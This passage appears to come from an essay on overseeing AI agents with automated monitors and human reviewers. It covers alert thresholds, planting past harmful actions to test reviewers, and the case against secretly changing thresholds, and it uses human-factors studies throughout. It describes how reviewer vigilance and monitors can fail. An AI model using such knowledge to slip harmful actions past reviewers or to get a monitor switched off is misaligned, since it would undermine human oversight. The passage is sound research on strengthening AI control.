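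Such a test should check whether people can recognise the planted items. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes, which look natural because they are real. An operator of AI agents could likewise reuse records of past harmful actions, provided there are enough of them that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to look. A graded alert gives reviewers the same kind of information about individual cases.

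### Changing the threshold without telling reviewers

An operator who moves a threshold to make reviewers skeptical may be tempted not to tell them. One objection is that this deceives the people responsible for oversight. They may have to answer for a harmful action they let through, and they cannot fairly judge how far to trust a monitor without knowing that it was adjusted to influence them.

Secrecy can also make their decisions worse. Suppose the reviewer in the table, with a k of 50, has learned from experience that 1.7% of alerts are real, and the operator then switches to the strict threshold without telling them. The reviewer keeps the old criterion and stops 50 of the 60 flagged harmful actions instead of 58. With a k of 1, the number falls from 29 to 9. The reviewer would eventually notice the change, but if the threshold changed regularly, like the alternating system in the cockpit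 experiments, the reviewer's estimate of how many alerts are real would keep going out of date.

Reviewers may also mistake a lenient threshold for a poor monitor. Someone who sees 57 false alarms for each true alert could easily conclude that the monitor cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones, although it separates them well (d′ = 2.8). If managers ask reviewers whether the monitor is worth keeping, that mistake could lead the managers to switch it off.

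It is less clear that a false description of the monitor would have much effect. In an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), which Schuler describes, people read statements that made an aid sound better or worse than it was, then used the aid, which was right 75% of the time. The statements did not change how much they complied with the aid or relied on it, and their experience with it seems to have mattered more. In the mammogram experiments, by contrast, lying to people about their own performance did change their behaviour.

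The operator could answer this objection by telling reviewers what the threshold is and why. For alerts, this should do little harm to the proposal, since reviewers would learn anyway that most of them are false. In the sonar experiment, people who knew the false-alarm rate were less inclined to copy the monitor's bias. But disclosure could defeat the purpose when the monitor is silent, because an honest operator of the strict monitor would have to say that only one unflagged action in 2,500 is harmful, and most people would find that reassuring. The students in Michigan checked less when they learned how safe the detector's silences were. If reviewers stay watchful only because they overestimate how much the monitor misses, the proposal depends on keeping them misinformed.

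Planting does not have this weakness. In the scheme Yin and colleagues propose, the reviewer knows the share of planted items and the size of the bonus in advance. The operator keeps secret only which items are planted, and can reveal that as soon as the reviewer has answered.

Conklin and colleagues suggest a safeguard for thresholds that have to change. Their system would record everything it hid from the crew, so that each decision could be inspected later, and would require the crew to review a sample of hidden cases regularly. With the same safeguard, reviewers of AI agents could see what a stricter threshold had hidden from them. The controllers at Guam had no such record of the altitude warnings they were not receiving.
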